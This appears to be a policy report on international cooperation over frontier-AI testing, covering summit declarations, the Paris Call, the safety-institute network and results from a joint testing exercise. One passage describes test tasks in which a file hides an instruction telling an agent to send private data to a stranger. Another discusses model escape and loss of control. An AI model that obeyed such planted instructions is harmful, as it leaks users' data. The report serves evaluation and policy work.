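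The companies at Seoul went further than the governments had, promising to define intolerable levels of risk and not to release a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Governments were supposed to settle common thresholds at the next summit, in Paris, but TVC News reported that the summit "went the other way". The US and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

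The declarations addressed testing again after the break-ins of summer 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued that September, has the strongest wording of the six statements. It calls for evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks" and proposes that UN members consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

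But the demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, as part of the safety protocols they should develop. The text does not specify whether the law should require the tests or companies should bind themselves to them. The list of signatories also lacked the most important countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the call a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Companies in the United States and China make almost all of the most capable models.

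### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a more cautious text with more important signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

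Of the six original countries, all but France had also backed the September call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the other five as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The statement stayed open to other countries, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

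Under the promise on outside testing, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These conditions allow a company that already works with outside testers to carry on as before, and give other companies several grounds for refusing.

In another, much tougher-sounding passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, backed by independent evaluation. This commitment could have a practical effect in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the EU's AI Act applies. Britain has no binding standards for frontier models, so companies there do not yet have any to comply with.

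Negotiators seem to have argued about how much checking to promise. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification" to the list.

The signatories' most practical promise, and probably their least noticed, is to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and build a shared public repository, which could include test tools and methods. This would let one institute check another's work. The largest gap would be American results, since CAISI has stopped publishing its own.

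The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. This is fair, but the Call is still a useful record of what OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted. They can hardly object in principle when a government that signed it asks for independent evaluation.

### The G7 and the United Nations

The G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, had already endorsed outside testing in 2023. The voluntary code of conduct it produced that year through the "Hiroshima process" asks developers to use "independent external testing measures" as well as their own tests.

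The G7's 2026 meeting produced less that is relevant to testing. Its members met partner countries and AI executives in Evian, France, on 17 June, according to a photograph caption published by the Center for American Progress. Trump attended with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, five days after his Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The Paris Call credits earlier efforts with laying its groundwork, citing the "commitments" of Seoul but only the "meeting" at Evian. This suggests that leaders made no promise on testing at Evian that was worth citing.

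The United Nations Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. This goes further than the September call for countries to explore a new institution, but it leaves open who would test models and whether companies would have to let them.

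American opposition is the main obstacle. In 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which studies the technology and has no power over companies. The administration is therefore unlikely to accept UN inspectors.

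Britain may have a better chance of getting both the United States and China into a discussion. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20, which includes both countries. After the Paris meeting, the British government planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

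### The network of institutes

Governments have moved faster to agree on methods, with most of the agreement among technical staff. This began with a statement of intent at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* reports that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of government institutes at the summit. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not join the network, and China and India are not members either.

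The American institute was the network's first chair. At the network's formal launch in November 2024, NIST described four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret results, and helping more countries take part.

In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" also suited an American administration that had removed the word from its own institute's title six months earlier.

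The United States has since become less active in the network. The British institute still listed the country as a member in July 2026, but the United States does not appear among the participants in the network's second and third joint exercises. Other members still use American work. Testers in the third exercise ran one set of hacking tasks with software from CAISI, and the network's first guidance document builds on a NIST publication.

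The network completed that guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. Members do not have to follow it.

Members also published their own views on open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except about details that would help attackers or spoil a test. France's institute advised testers who are short of time to start by working out which results would change someone's decision. This advice would help many of the smaller institutes, which cannot test everything.

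### What the joint exercises found

The first exercise, in late 2024, was a pilot on one of Meta's Llama models. In the second, Singapore, Japan and Britain led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The third was much larger, with teams from eight countries and the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested AI agents, which use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks. The teams withheld the models' names because they wanted to compare testing methods rather than publish assessments of products.

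Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and a model passed these by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. To pass these, a model had to avoid the trap without refusing the request.

The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. English came out slightly ahead overall, but not for every model and type of risk. Canada's team compared English with Farsi:

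| Model | Passed in English | Passed in Farsi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger model, closed weights | 57.1% | 47.4% |
| Smaller model, open weights | 24.4% | 20.5% |

For the larger model, this is a difference of 15 tasks, 89 against 74. If the two sets of tasks were independent samples, the margin of error on the gap would be about 11 points, slightly more than the gap. The tasks were translations of each other, which should reduce the uncertainty, but each model attempted them only once in each language.

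One result went the other way. On tasks about private information, the smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the model was worse at using the tools it needed to follow the harmful instructions in Farsi, not that it was more careful. A government that looked only at the score could easily miss this. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

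The choice of judge also affected the scores. Human graders and two other AI models each graded the answers. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, although both were stricter in Mandarin. Two governments could therefore give the same model the same tasks and report different results because one used an AI judge and the other used people.

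Britain led the part on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks, usually with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Some other choices mattered a lot:

- Which set of tasks the testers used had the biggest effect. Both models did far worse on the set designed for professionals.
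- Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set by about 39%. It had little effect on the other model.
- On the easier set, each model solved about half of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, so its score depended heavily on how testers counted attempts.
- Mistakes in the tests lowered some scores. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

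Doubling the computing limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped either model. The British institute later found that stronger models kept improving well beyond that point. A single limit for all models would therefore be a poor standard, and the exercise's recommendation is instead to find the point where extra computing stops helping.

The network's work is more valuable than it sounds, because British and Japanese scores for the same model may not be comparable until institutes agree on the judge, the settings and how to count attempts.

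### Who gets access to the models

Britain and the United States have the closest testing partnership. In April 2024 they agreed to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. In September 2025 they signed a wider technology agreement that again promised cooperation between their testing institutes. The United States reportedly suspended that agreement in December over a trade dispute. The institutes still tested Kimi K3 together the following July, so their working relationship seems more durable than the agreements between their governments.

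Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, though, so the joint test did not require the United States to share anything of its own. Britain gets access to American models mainly through its agreements with the companies. That is convenient while Washington does not object, but Britain could lose access if the US government ordered the companies to withhold their models.

The shift to classified tests and export controls makes this a real risk. An ally might need the Commerce Department's permission to examine a controlled model. The companies could also face contradictory demands. If the European Commission asked for a model's weights and Washington refused a licence to hand them over, the developer would have to break one side's rules or keep the model out of Europe.

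Secrecy will affect some allies more than others. The NSA, which runs the American hacking benchmark, already exchanges intelligence with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and these agencies may learn some of the results that way. France, Germany and Japan have weaker claims to the results, even though their banks and power grids face the same attacks.

### Does the American framework stop companies from sharing?

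Nobody outside the programme can say for certain, because the framework is still unpublished and the June order does not settle the question. Conner still listed it as open in October.

Available evidence suggests that the framework does not impose a complete ban. The White House said the framework was final on 3 August. The British institute then studied GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, and tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Both models are strong at hacking and came from American companies that work closely with officials, so a ban would probably have covered them.

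Other possible explanations are that Britain has an exemption, that officials approved each case, or that the companies did not submit these models to the framework. No similar evidence exists for most other allies. For countries such as France or Japan, the answer in practice may depend less on the text than on whether an American official objects.

Governments could go further by accepting one another's test results. In medicine, the United States and the European Union accept many of each other's factory inspections, but each decides for itself which drugs to approve. A similar arrangement for AI could spare a developer from repeating the same hacking test for several governments. Both sides would need to be able to inspect the tests, which would rule out classified benchmarks.

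### Washington and Beijing

Official contact between the United States and China has produced very little on testing. Their officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the published results were mostly about trade. Both governments backed the New Delhi declaration a few months later, but neither seems to have announced any plan to test models jointly or exchange test results.

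In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. It would give Beijing a forum it can shape, but American companies seem unlikely to submit unreleased models to it.

The United States and China test each other's AI, but the United States has better access. CAISI can download many of the best Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT private and do not offer either service in China, so Chinese officials have to rely heavily on what Western companies and institutes publish.

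### Can rivals agree on tests?

This imbalance is one argument that rivalry makes common testing impossible. The United States already gets most of what it wants from Chinese models without asking, so it has little reason to offer access in return. A good hacking test also reveals which attacks its developers know about, and neither government wants to share that with the other. Even if both ran the same test, each might suspect the other of hiding its best model or training it to fail.

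Governments have often agreed on how to measure something before they agreed on what to do about it. In 1875, seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention, which set up a common laboratory for weights and measures. They included France and Germany, which had been at war four years earlier. In 1958, American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva with colleagues from several other countries and agreed on a system for detecting nuclear explosions. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed five years later. It left out underground tests, largely because the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on inspections.

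These examples support the reply only in part. Knowing the exact length of a metre doesn't help anyone attack a power grid. Instruments can detect many nuclear explosions from another country, but testing an unreleased model requires its owner's help. Agreement on measurement can also take a long time to produce trust. National laboratories did not formally agree to recognise each other's calibration certificates until 1999, 124 years after the Metre Convention, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

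The argument from rivalry is therefore strongest for hacking, where each side gains from secrecy, and much weaker for loss of control, because neither government benefits if the other's model escapes. China's September framework and the Paris Call both treat loss of control as a serious danger. Officials in Washington and Beijing could start by agreeing on what counts as an escape, how many attempts a test should include and how quickly to warn each other. They could do this without showing each other a model or a hacking technique.
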